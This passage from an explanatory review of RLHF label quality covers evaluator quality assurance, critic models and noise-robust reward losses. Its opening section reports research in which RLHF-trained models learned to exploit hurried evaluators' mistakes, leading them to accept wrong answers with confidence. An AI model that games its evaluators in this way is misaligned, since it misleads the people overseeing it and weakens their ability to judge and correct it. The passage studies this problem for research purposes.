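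The study is weaker evidence about where those flaws came from. The time limits applied to the people who judged the finished models, not to those whose labels trained the reward models. In the first row of the table, the training labels came from people told to do their best without a time limit, so hurried labelling can't explain why the overall error rate rose by 15.6 points, twice as much as with the general preferences. For programs, the researchers simulated human labels instead of collecting them. They rewarded any program that passed two simple tests, after a pilot study showed that evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own. That reward matched human judgments nearly as well as one person's judgments matched another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

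Many of the evaluators' errors may not have been simple mistakes either. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 3,800 words. An evaluator would have to read well over 1,000 words a minute to finish one in three minutes. More care within the time allowed would not have helped much, though another ten or fifteen minutes might have.

The result also makes Casper and colleagues' distinction between tractable and fundamental problems less clear, because they class models' ability to exploit evaluators' errors as fundamental. For example, evaluators' tendency to trust confident answers could begin as a tractable problem and become a fundamental one once a policy learns to exploit it.

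Wen and colleagues studied models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in today's systems. They also warn that developers who spot-check outputs could be misled in the same way as their evaluators. Asking evaluators how sure they are may not solve this, because on the passage questions more of them accepted wrong answers with complete confidence after RLHF than before.

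## Preventing and catching mistakes during data collection

Casper and colleagues name quality assurance as a remedy for simple mistakes but don't describe it. OpenAI's two summarisation projects, published a year apart, are the best example of what it involves, because several researchers worked on both and changed how they managed evaluators after the first project went wrong.

### Gold questions and fast turnaround

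Ziegler and colleagues had little direct contact with their evaluators. Their software sent each comparison to Scale AI, which passed it to a freelancer and returned the choice. The researchers explained the task through written instructions and about 100 comparisons labeled with their own choices.

Scale tested its freelancers with gold questions, which are comparisons with known answers mixed into the ordinary work. Scale chose them from a large pool of outputs from the original model, keeping those on which several trusted evaluators agreed. It used the results to maintain a running estimate of each freelancer's accuracy.

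This works well for catching people who click at random, but it is a poor test of evaluators on hard comparisons. Suppose evaluators are wrong on 5% of the easy half of comparisons and 33% of the hard half, and that three trusted evaluators with the same error rates must agree before a comparison becomes a gold question. About 86% of the easy comparisons will qualify, but only 34% of the hard ones. A typical evaluator will then have about 14% of their gold answers marked wrong, while their true error rate across all comparisons is 19%. About one in nine of the hard gold questions will have the wrong answer, because all three trusted evaluators made the same mistake.

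The test leaves out most ambiguous comparisons, although they were common in the real work, where the summaries often all came from the same policy. Even the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. When a freelancer disagreed with them, Scale couldn't easily tell whether the freelancer had been careless or had weighed accuracy against coverage differently.

The fast turnaround made matters worse. Ziegler and colleagues wanted labels on the policy's latest answers, so they retrained the reward model 19 times during each run and kept at least 1,000 requests waiting for evaluators. Judging a person's accuracy takes longer than that schedule allowed. Take a careful evaluator who is wrong 10% of the time and a hurried one who is wrong 20% of the time:

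| Rule for dismissal | Careful evaluators dismissed | Hurried evaluators dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more wrong out of 20 gold questions | 13% | 59% |
| 15 or more wrong out of 100 gold questions | 7% | 92% |

The second rule is much better, but if one item in ten is a gold question, each evaluator supplies 900 real labels before Scale can apply it. Ziegler and colleagues report that by the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that person's labels might already have trained the reward model, and that they often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had finished. The gold questions also became easier to recognise as training went on, because they came from the original model and fewer and fewer of the real comparisons did.

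In one run, a coding error reversed the reward, and evaluators had no quick way to raise an alarm. The instructions told them to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep and found out after training had ended. They suggest letting any evaluator stop a run, as Toyota's "Andon cord" lets factory workers stop a production line.

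### Training evaluators and talking to them

Stiennon and colleagues did many comparisons themselves and discussed disagreements with a few hired evaluators before writing instructions for a larger group. New evaluators went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement, and paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison. Hourly pay removed the financial reward for rushing, though the speed requirement presumably kept some of the pressure.

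Before comparing two summaries, evaluators had to write down what they thought each one meant without seeing the original post. This could help them catch unclear summaries, because an evaluator who has already read the post can fill in the right meaning without noticing the problem. In one post from the paper, a young man asks for advice about his first ever date and mentions that he once had a girlfriend for three years but never went on dates with her. His own summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which someone who hasn't read the post might take to mean that he has just left a long relationship, or that he is finally taking his partner on a date.

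Most comparisons went to only one person, but 10% to 20% of each evaluator's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used agreement rates on this pool as a crude measure of quality and showed evaluators cases where they had disagreed. Evaluators could ask questions in a chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements on video calls. Most batches also included comparisons between the same early model's summaries and human ones, so that the researchers could detect a gradual shift in standards from a change in the win rate. The win rate stayed roughly constant, but this check could not catch a bad habit that evaluators had from the start.

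The raw agreement rates from the two projects aren't comparable, because evaluators chose the best of four summaries in 2019 and the better of two in 2020. Correcting for chance, as Cohen's kappa does, puts them on a similar footing:

| | 2019: agreement | 2019: corrected for chance | 2020: agreement | 2020: corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with one another | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |
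| Researchers with evaluators | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |

The researchers agreed with one another about as well in both years, so the second task probably wasn't much easier, but their agreement with evaluators roughly tripled. If the 2019 paper's main text (46%) is right rather than its appendix (38%), the corrected figure for that year is 0.28, and agreement with evaluators still nearly doubled.

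This is good evidence that the new system as a whole brought evaluators closer to the researchers, but not that any particular measure did. Stiennon and colleagues introduced the measures together and tightened them as the project went on, with no comparison group that lacked training, hourly pay or written interpretations. They also used agreement to decide which evaluators to keep, which can raise average agreement even if training has no effect. For example, if half the applicants agree with the researchers 81% of the time and the other half 65%, dismissing the second half raises average agreement from 73% to 81%. A developer could separate these effects by randomly assigning new evaluators to different versions of the process and keeping all of them until the trial ends.

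### Screening applicants

For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened applicants more formally, partly because the work involved sensitive requests. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked several answers to each user request, and the researchers compared these flags and rankings with their own. Applicants also wrote replies to sensitive requests, which the researchers scored out of 7, and listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and an average writing score of 6, but made the final choice subjectively.

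Even careful people may struggle to meet an agreement threshold of 75%. The researchers in the 2020 summarisation project agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so if InstructGPT's test had been equally difficult, a typical researcher would have fallen slightly short. A strict threshold on difficult comparisons tends to select people who share the researchers' tastes, as well as people who are careful.

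The unscreened group of InstructGPT evaluators agreed with one another more often than the screened group did, so the agreement rates provide no evidence that screening reduced mistakes. Screening may still have improved how evaluators handled sensitive material, which agreement on ordinary requests doesn't measure.

### Three labels for one comparison, or one label for three

Asking three evaluators and taking the majority choice raised agreement with OpenAI's researchers from 72% to 77%, almost as much as would be expected if the evaluators' errors were independent. But it tripled the cost of each comparison, and the same money could have bought single labels for three different comparisons.

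The formula for random mistakes gives a rough idea of whether it is better to label one comparison three times or three comparisons once each. If evaluators are wrong 16% of the time, a single label is worth about 0.46 of a perfect one. The majority of three labels is wrong 7% of the time, so it is worth about 0.74. Single labels for three different comparisons are worth 1.39 in total, almost twice as much. Stiennon and colleagues mostly collected single labels.

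A developer can reduce the cost of voting by asking a third person only when the first two disagree. This gives the same result as always asking three people, but at this error rate it needs an average of 2.27 labels per comparison. Single labels are still better value for training if the developer has enough different comparisons to label and the mistakes are mostly random.

Voting is more useful for test data, where wrong labels make a good reward model look worse than it is. A perfect reward model would appear 84% accurate on single labels and 93% accurate on majority votes. Ziegler and colleagues used three evaluators per comparison for their final evaluations, but in training they repeated only 5% of questions, each with five people, to monitor agreement.

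Yeh and colleagues suggest collecting extra judgments where they are most likely to matter. Evaluators would recheck any label that every reward model in a committee disagreed with, and more evaluators would judge comparisons that split the committee. Their eight models unanimously disagreed with 7.1% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset. Rechecking those would take about seven extra judgments per 100 labels, compared with 200 to get three labels for every comparison. If the earlier estimate of obvious mistakes is right, the seven rechecks could correct four or five errors.

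Yeh and colleagues didn't test this with working evaluators. Evaluators who know that eight models disagree with them may just defer to the models, so it would be better to send the comparison back without saying why, or to mix it with undisputed ones.

### Why discarding weak labels can backfire

Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the least reliable labels generally made their reward model less accurate. Evaluators had recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale, and the researchers estimated, for each evaluator, the level above which labels would match the researchers' own 80% of the time. Labels below that level were less useful than the others, but including them still improved the model. Dropping the evaluators with poorer agreement rates "did not help" either. The paper gives no figures for these results, so it isn't clear how much the filtering reduced accuracy.

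A simple calculation shows why weak labels can be worth keeping. Suppose that 60 labels come from people who are wrong 10% of the time, and 40 from people who are wrong 30% of the time. If the mistakes are random and every label counts equally, all 100 labels together are worth about 41 perfect ones, while the better 60 alone are worth only 38. If the weaker group is wrong 40% of the time, the full set is worth only 31, so discarding that group's labels helps. The two options break even when the weaker group is wrong about 33% of the time. OpenAI had already dismissed its poorest performers, so the remaining weak evaluators were probably better than that. (Training methods can also give weaker labels less weight instead of discarding them.)

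A careful evaluator may also have low confidence in a label because the two summaries are similar. If a developer drops every low-confidence label, the reward model trains mostly on obvious comparisons and sees few close ones, which become more common as the policy improves.

### When cleaning did help

Yeh and colleagues used eight reward models to check the labels in Anthropic's data. Their method flipped the labels that all eight models disagreed with, on the grounds that most were plain mistakes. In the harmlessness data, it also removed comparisons where only one to three models agreed with the label, because both answers were often bad. These removals came to roughly 8% of the whole dataset. The method kept all other labels, including those that probably reflected differences in taste.

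They then trained policies with DPO on the original and cleaned data. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers to 100 prompts and judged the policy trained on cleaned data to be at least as good 77% of the time. That figure includes ties, so it isn't a win rate. A ninth reward model, which hadn't taken part in the cleaning, also scored each policy's answers:

| Treatment of the labels | Average score |
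|---|---|
| No cleaning | 5.30 |
| Remove labels that no model supported | 5.49 |
| Flip labels that no model supported | 6.00 |
| Remove labels that three or fewer models supported | 7.14 |
| Flip labels that three or fewer models supported | 7.40 |
| The method of Yeh and colleagues | 7.32 |

By this measure, treating each cause differently did no better than flipping every label that most of the models contradicted. This is a little worrying because many of those labels reflected taste or a choice between two bad answers, so flipping them couldn't have corrected a mistake. It may only have moved the labels closer to what reward models score highly.

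This is probably one reason the result differs from OpenAI's. Stiennon and colleagues filtered labels using evaluators' confidence and agreement, and measured how well the reward model predicted human choices. Yeh and colleagues filtered labels using the judgments of eight existing reward models, at least five of which had been trained partly on the same Anthropic dataset, and measured success mostly with GPT-4o and another reward model. A policy trained on their cleaned data could score better because the labels contain fewer mistakes, because it has learned the models' preferences, or both. They also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but the second figure comes from a cleaned test set, in which the hardest labels to predict had been flipped or removed.

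OpenAI had also managed its evaluators much more closely than Anthropic had, so Anthropic's dataset probably contained more simple mistakes for a filter to find.

A broader test suggests that cleaning often fails. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, applied 13 cleaning methods to four datasets, some labelled by people and some by models, and trained a policy on each cleaned version. The best method, which removed comparisons when more than half of six outside reward models disagreed with the label, produced the highest average score on all four datasets. But cleaning lowered the score in 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. For some methods, the main comparison used the best of four cut-offs, so an ordinary developer might get worse results.

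Five of the methods came in two versions, one that removed suspect labels and one that flipped them. Flipping lowered the score in 17 of 20 cases, and removal in 7 of 20. Yeh and Li explain that flipping helps only if the evaluator chose the wrong answer, while removal also gets rid of comparisons that were bad for other reasons. They looked at 50 comparisons that the best method had flagged in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions that included no product information. More careful evaluators could not have fixed these prompts, but the developer could have removed them before paying anyone to judge the answers.

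Some of the results are hard to explain by label quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the labels that all six models rejected cut the average score from 6.32 to 3.27, but removing a larger group that included all of those labels raised it to 8.48. Differences between training runs may account for part of this. Models also did nearly all the judging, which was checked against human judgments on 50 prompts from one dataset. Yeh and Li acknowledge that their tests can't measure how many wrong labels a method catches or how many correct ones it removes.

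### Letting evaluators decline to choose

Yeh and colleagues recommend adding a "both are bad" option so that evaluators don't have to choose between two bad answers, and leaving comparisons marked this way out of the training data. When the evaluators who relabelled their sample used this option, they almost always explained why in detail.

Forcing evaluators to choose between answers they consider equal does limited harm if they choose at random, but more if they break ties in the same way, such as by picking the longer answer. Letting them mark a tie or "both are bad" would prevent that.

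The drawback is that evaluators may use such an option to get through difficult comparisons quickly. Yeh and colleagues avoided this by asking for an explanation, which takes time and would be expensive for hundreds of thousands of labels. They did not test the option in large-scale collection. OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluations of InstructGPT used a narrower rule. When outputs were similarly helpful but flawed in different ways, evaluators had to consider which was more likely to harm the user, and mark a tie only if that was unclear. This rule makes it harder to use ties to avoid thinking, though a developer would still need to watch for evaluators who choose them unusually often.

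### Critiques written by a model

Another way to catch mistakes is to point out possible problems before the evaluator decides. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary instead of choosing between several summaries, because two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real. OpenAI later trained models to write such descriptions.

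McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to comment on computer code written by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They had evaluators insert subtle bugs into the code, describe each one, and then rate critiques of the altered code. An inserted bug works like a gold question, because the developer knows what a good critique should find. To keep the bugs from being too easy to find, the evaluators also checked that an existing critic model sometimes missed each one.

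One example in the paper is a program that should open files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". It checks whether the file's location starts with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that this is insecure, because files in a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass. A programmer who had approved the code would probably see the problem once it was pointed out.

For naturally occurring bugs, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught far more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' Python programming experience and spent a median of 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues think people missed more bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, and secondarily because they lacked specialist knowledge and some of the bugs were difficult. Only the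 first of these problems seems fixable with more care.

They also tried a critic on ChatGPT training data that one evaluator had rated "flawless", most of it unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique available. In 24% of these reviews, the person agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second evaluator rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating.

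These figures suggest that critiques make rechecking more efficient, since about one review in four found a serious problem, compared with one in seventeen without the critic's help. They don't show that the critic found four times as many bad answers, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, while the 6% comes from answers rated flawless in general. If the critic had reported problems in a quarter of the answers, for example, it would have exposed serious problems in 6% of them all.

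CriticGPT's main drawback was that it invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. People who edited its critiques produced fewer of these false alarms than CriticGPT alone and wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone. They often deleted its comments but added their own less often, so they may have been better at rejecting bad suggestions than at finding problems it had missed.

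Developers can adjust how long the critic's critiques are, and longer ones catch more real bugs but also report more false ones. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would produce the best labels for RLHF, because testing it would require collecting separate data and training a separate model for each setting. They assume that catching more bugs leads to a better policy, but warn that critics could introduce consistent biases. For example, if a critic repeatedly flagged the same harmless programming habit, evaluators who trusted it would all rate code with that habit lower.

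## Training reward models to tolerate wrong labels

Some wrong labels get past any system of checks, so researchers also look for ways to limit their effect when training a reward model. Unless researchers recheck every label, they have to assume something about where the mistakes are. The simplest methods assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Others estimate an error rate for each evaluator, or try to identify individual wrong labels.

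### One error rate for every label

The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues that popularised RLHF already allowed for carelessness by assuming that people respond at random 10% of the time. Half of those random responses would be wrong, so this amounts to an error rate of 5% even when the better output is obvious.

Let s be the gap between the two outputs' scores, counted in favour of the recorded choice. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the recorded choice a probability of σ(s). With an error rate of ε, the probability becomes

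$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(s) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-s)$$

This probability never falls below ε, so with ε at 5% no single label can add more than −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. The random-response assumption also changes how strongly a wrong label pushes the reward model. Suppose the model already scores poem A 3 points above poem B, and a careless evaluator records B as better. The label pushes with a strength of 0.95 under the standard loss and 0.44 under the random-response assumption. If A is 5 points ahead, the strengths are 0.99 and 0.11. A label that contradicts something the reward model has learned firmly therefore hardly moves it. This helps if the label is careless, but it also slows the correction of anything the model has learned wrongly.

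Label smoothing is another common method. It treats each label as if it were partly the opposite label:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(s) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-s), \qquad \ell(s) = -\ln \sigma(s)$$

With ε at 10%, this loss is lowest when the reward model gives the recorded choice a probability of 90%, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2. Memorising a single label by widening its gap beyond that raises the loss. But smoothing pulls every gap towards zero, and random mistakes have already made the gaps too small.

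Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose a loss that subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

$$\hat\ell(s) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(s) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-s)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If s now stands for the gap in favour of the correct choice, an evaluator records that choice with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε. The average of the corrected loss is then

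$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(s) + \varepsilon\,\hat\ell(-s) = \frac{\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2\big]\,\ell(s) + \big[\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\big]\,\ell(-s)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

$$= \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(s)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(s)$$

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss that labels without mistakes would have given. For example, if the reward model scores the correct poem 1.39 higher than the other and 16% of labels are wrong, the corrected loss is −0.10 for a correct label and 1.94 for a wrong one. Weighted by how often each kind of label occurs, these average 0.22, the same as the ordinary loss on a correct label.

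The next table compares the four losses at an error rate of 16%. The first column of figures shows the gap a reward model learns from many labels under each loss when careful evaluators would choose A 80% of the time, a true gap of 1.39. The second shows how strongly one wrong label pushes the model when it already scores the correct output 3 points higher.

| Loss | Gap learned (true gap 1.39) | Push from one wrong label |
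|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Label smoothing | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Random-response assumption | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| Corrected loss | 1.39 | 1.19 |

Chowdhury and colleagues criticise the random-response loss because, as they correctly note, its average doesn't equal the clean loss. But both losses are lowest at the same gap between the two responses' rewards, and the reward model needs only that gap.

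Unlike the random-response loss, the corrected loss increases the influence of every label, including the wrong ones, and relies on correct labels to outnumber them. When a developer has only one label per comparison and a reward model large enough to memorise it, the corrected loss falls without limit as the reward gap grows in the label's favour. It could therefore encourage memorisation, which label smoothing prevents. It also can't recover the information lost to mistakes. Chowdhury and colleagues show that their method still needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as training on clean data.

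Both the random-response loss and the corrected loss need the right value of ε. In the example above, where the true rate is 16%, a developer who assumes 10% gets a gap of 1.13, and one who assumes 25% gets 2.29. At an assumed rate of 30%, mistakes would more than account for every label for B, and the loss keeps pushing the gap up without limit.

### Robust DPO in practice

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrected loss mainly with DPO, and they call the combination robust DPO. DPO uses the policy itself as the reward model. An answer's score depends on how much more likely the policy is to write it than the starting model was.

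In their first experiment, GPT-2 Large, an old and small language model, continued film reviews from their opening words, and an automatic classifier scored how positive each review was. The researchers kept only pairs with clearly different scores, leaving 10,000 for training, and flipped each label with 40% probability. They also used the same losses to train a separate reward model, which they then used for ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives the average score of reviews written by the trained policies, where 1 is about the best possible.

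| Training labels and loss | DPO | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| No flips, standard loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, standard loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The corrected loss did best in both settings. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that label smoothing doesn't mitigate the noise, but their results show this only for DPO. With a separate reward model, smoothing recovered almost half of the lost performance. The test also suits the corrected loss very well, because the researchers flipped labels at a constant rate, as the formula assumes, and that rate, 40%, is far above most estimates for human evaluators.

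They then used Anthropic's human labels without adding any flips. The error rate of these labels is unknown, so they tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and kept 10%, which gave the best accuracy on test comparisons. Their method raised the win rate of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters against the answers that evaluators had preferred. The improvement over the model's starting point was 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for standard DPO and 39.2% for label smoothing. With GPT-2 Large, the improvements were 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%, respectively.

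These gains are modest, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. The researchers tuned ε for their own method and used the same value for label smoothing, which might have done better with a different one. The best value, 10%, was the lowest they tried, so it doesn't measure how many of Anthropic's labels are wrong.

### An error rate for each evaluator

If several people judge the same comparisons, a developer can estimate how accurate each of them is without knowing any of the right answers. The standard method comes from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. The method estimates the evaluators' error rates and the correct labels together, using each estimate to improve the other.

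Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe judge the same 2,000 comparisons, each with a right answer. All three agree on 995. Ana disagrees with the other two on 185, Ben on 275 and Chloe on 545.

The method can begin by treating the majority's choice as correct. On that basis, Ana is wrong 9% of the time, Ben 14% and Chloe 27%. It then uses these rates to reconsider the labels. When Ana is outvoted, her better record gives her a 37% chance of being right, so each of those comparisons now counts partly as a correct label and partly as an error. The method recalculates all three error rates from these partial counts, reconsiders the labels, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

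In this example, the estimated error rates settle at 5% for Ana, 20% for Ben and 35% for Chloe. At these rates, Ana has a 72% chance of being right when Ben and Chloe both disagree with her, so the method chooses her label over theirs. About 9% of the majority's labels are wrong, compared with 5% of the labels the method chooses.

The evidence for Ana's skill is how often the three agree with each other. She agrees with Ben on 77% of comparisons and with Chloe on 63.5%, but Ben and Chloe agree on only 59%. If everyone errs independently, the person who agrees most with the others must be the most accurate.

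Evaluators who copy a chatbot violate that assumption. If two of three evaluators copy a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, and the third works honestly and is wrong 16% of the time, the method will estimate that the copiers never make mistakes and that the honest evaluator is wrong 23% of the time.

### Weighting evaluators by reliability

Huang and colleagues used a version of Dawid and Skene's method to estimate which comparisons are ties and how reliable the evaluators are. Their training method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, drops every comparison estimated to be a tie and weights the rest according to how much reliable evaluators agree.

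To find the weight, they ignore evaluators who marked a tie and calculate P, the share of the remaining evaluators' total reliability that belongs to those who chose the first answer. The agreement score c is then 1 minus the entropy of P, a standard measure of uncertainty:

$$c = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P), \qquad \text{weight} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \tanh c\big)$$

Suppose evaluators with reliability scores of 0.8 and 0.6 choose the first answer and one with a score of 0.5 chooses the second. P is 1.4/1.9, or 0.74, so c is 0.17 and the weight is 0.58. A unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and an exact split gets 0.5. The weighting is fairly gentle, since an exact split still counts more than half as much as a unanimous comparison.

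Huang and colleagues tested the method on human labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, without artificially flipping any. They trained Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SimPO, each with and without the reliability estimates. They compared the resulting models on two standard benchmarks in which a language model judges answers against those of an older GPT-4 model.

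The reliability estimates improved 32 of the 36 results and worsened four. For Llama 3 trained with DPO on MultiPref, the length-adjusted win rate on one benchmark rose from 35.6% to 38.3%, and the win rate on the other rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Most of the other gains with DPO and IPO were smaller, and only 5 of the 24 comparisons using those methods showed a statistically significant improvement.

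The reliability estimates helped most with SimPO, which sometimes failed badly without them. On HelpSteer2, training with SimPO alone cut Llama 3's unadjusted win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. Adding the estimates raised it to 25.6%, still lower than before training. A gain like this shows that the estimates can limit the damage from an unstable training method, which is less useful to a developer who could choose a stable one.

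Huang and colleagues also tested their method with each part removed in turn. Removing the reliability estimates reduced the results to about those of standard DPO, while removing the weighting left most of the improvement. The benefit therefore comes mainly from deciding which comparisons to keep and which answer won. Dropping ties may account for much of it, because the method finds more than twice as many ties in MultiPref as simple averaging does.

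They compared their method with a simpler one that drops the comparisons on which evaluators reported the least confidence. This raised the win rate on the second benchmark from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half the gain from the full method, but had little effect on the first. Dropping the same number of comparisons at random, or dropping those with the closest votes, would better test how much the estimates of individual skill add.

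Many developers couldn't use this method because it needs several labels for each comparison. Huang and colleagues found very few public datasets that provide them. HelpSteer2 does, but it doesn't identify its evaluators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of scores as one person. They defend this by pointing out that the positions differ systematically, for example in how high their scores are, and that the method still improved results. But the differences could also come from how someone ordered the list, and the researchers accept that the substitute may add noise.

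### Treating wrong labels as outliers

Even a reliable evaluator sometimes misreads a prompt, so an average error rate for that person says little about any particular label. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead give each comparison its own adjustment, δ, which training chooses along with the scores. The loss for a comparison becomes

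$$-\ln \sigma(s + \delta) + \lambda\,|\delta|$$

A positive δ lets the reward model account for a surprising label without changing its scores as much. The second term charges a price for doing so, which keeps most adjustments at zero. This reflects the assumption that wrong labels are outliers, rare exceptions in mostly correct data. For a given gap s, the best adjustment is

$$\delta = \max\big\{\ln(1/\lambda - 1) - s,\; 0\big\}$$

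With λ at 0.8, δ stays at zero unless the reward model gives the recorded choice a probability below 20%. If poem A is 3 points ahead and an evaluator records B, s is −3 and δ is 1.61. The label then affects the reward model as though A were only 1.39 points ahead, with a strength of 0.8 instead of 0.95. The method caps every label's strength at λ, which limits the influence of a suspected mistake but doesn't remove it. A developer could lower λ to 0.3 to limit mistakes more, but this would also weaken correct labels on close comparisons.

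Bukharin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, scores learned from corrupted labels can be as accurate as those learned from clean ones. This is weaker support for the method than it seems, because the proof requires the number of wrong labels to grow more slowly than the dataset, while ordinary inattention produces a roughly constant share of them. The proof also uses a penalty that corresponds to setting λ to 1 in the formula above. At that value every δ is zero and the method is the same as standard training, so the theorem describes how accurate standard training is with a few outliers.

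Their experiments are better evidence. In the first set, they trained three simulated robots to move, using labels generated from the true reward with three kinds of artificial mistake:

- Some labels were random, especially on close comparisons.
- Some came from a simulated evaluator who gave too much weight to the last moments of each clip.
- Others were wrong on the clearest comparisons, where the two clips differed most.

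The method did better than the standard loss in every case except one, in which only about 6% of labels were wrong. With a medium level of random mistakes, it raised the performance of a robot called Ant from 0.67 to 0.85, where 1 is the performance of a policy trained on the true reward. When a quarter of the labels were wrong and the mistakes were on the clearest comparisons, policies trained with either loss mostly failed, scoring between 0.08 and 0.26. The researchers also chose training settings using the true reward, which a developer working with human evaluators doesn't have.

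Bukharin and colleagues then added the adjustments to DPO and trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic's labels and on the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the answers to 800 test prompts against those of the starting model, and the table gives the win rates.

| Training method | Anthropic dialogue | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
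| DPO with dropout | 61.9% | 53.9% |
| SLiC-HF | 62.3% | 58.4% |
| Filter the data, then train again | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| DPO with adjustments | 64.1% | 62.1% |

Dropout is a general way to reduce memorisation, and SLiC-HF is an alternative to DPO. The filtering method trained one model, removed comparisons where that model didn't score the recorded choice far enough above the other response, and trained a second model on the rest. It did about as well as the adjustments on summaries, with twice as much training, but did worse than standard DPO on dialogue. With 800 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the adjustments' lead over standard DPO is probably real, but their lead over SLiC-HF on dialogue could be due to chance.

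The method gave a positive δ to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that the summary data contains more mistakes. But OpenAI's evaluators agreed with researchers much more often than Anthropic's did, which suggests the opposite. The share also depends on λ and on the model's confidence, since a model that has trouble predicting dialogue labels will rarely give a label a very low probability. The flagged labels do seem worse than average, because Claude 3 agreed with them less often than with the others.

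### Leaving suspect labels out

A stricter approach leaves out suspected mistakes. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) assumes that a known share ε of labels may be corrupt and trains the reward model on only the 1 − ε of comparisons that it can fit best. With 1,000 comparisons and an ε of 16%, it would use 840 and leave out the 160 that fit worst.

Pan and colleagues add a comparison between similar examples. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two sets of items at the lowest total cost. One set contains the labelled answers, and the other contains the same answers with the reward model's predictions. The cost of matching answer i with prediction j is

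$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

Here z is a list of numbers representing an answer's meaning, r<sub>i</sub> is the label for answer i, and r̂<sub>j</sub> is the prediction for answer j. The penalty for matching two answers is small when they have similar meanings and the label for one fits the prediction for the other.

Suppose five nearly identical answers explain how to reset a password. Evaluators labelled four of them "good" and one "bad", and the reward model gives each a 90% chance of being good. The second part of the cost is 0.11 for each "good" label and 2.30 for the "bad" one. Standard training has to fit all five labels, while SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of the data. With κ at 80%, it matches the four "good" labels and leaves out the "bad" one. It then updates the reward model on the matched labels, recalculates the costs and matches again.

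Pan and colleagues set κ, the share of samples SelectiveRM keeps, to 1 minus the share of labels that Cleanlab flags. This is risky when Cleanlab overestimates the share of wrong labels. By this rule, SelectiveRM would leave out 39% of the samples in Anthropic's data.

They tested the method on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, partly because Cleanlab flagged few of the labels in these datasets. They turned each answer's rating into "good" or "bad", flipped 20% of the training labels, and trained a small network on top of an existing reward model. The table gives the average squared error on unflipped test labels, where lower is better. F-correction resembles the random-response assumption, but estimates error rates separately for "good" and "bad" labels. ILDE had the lowest average squared error of the 15 rival methods.

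| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| F-correction | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| ILDE | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM clearly improved on standard training, but only slightly on the best alternative. ILDE had a lower average absolute error than SelectiveRM on HelpSteer. Most of SelectiveRM's gain came from leaving out some labels. A version that ignored similarity in meaning had errors of 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062, close to those of the full method.

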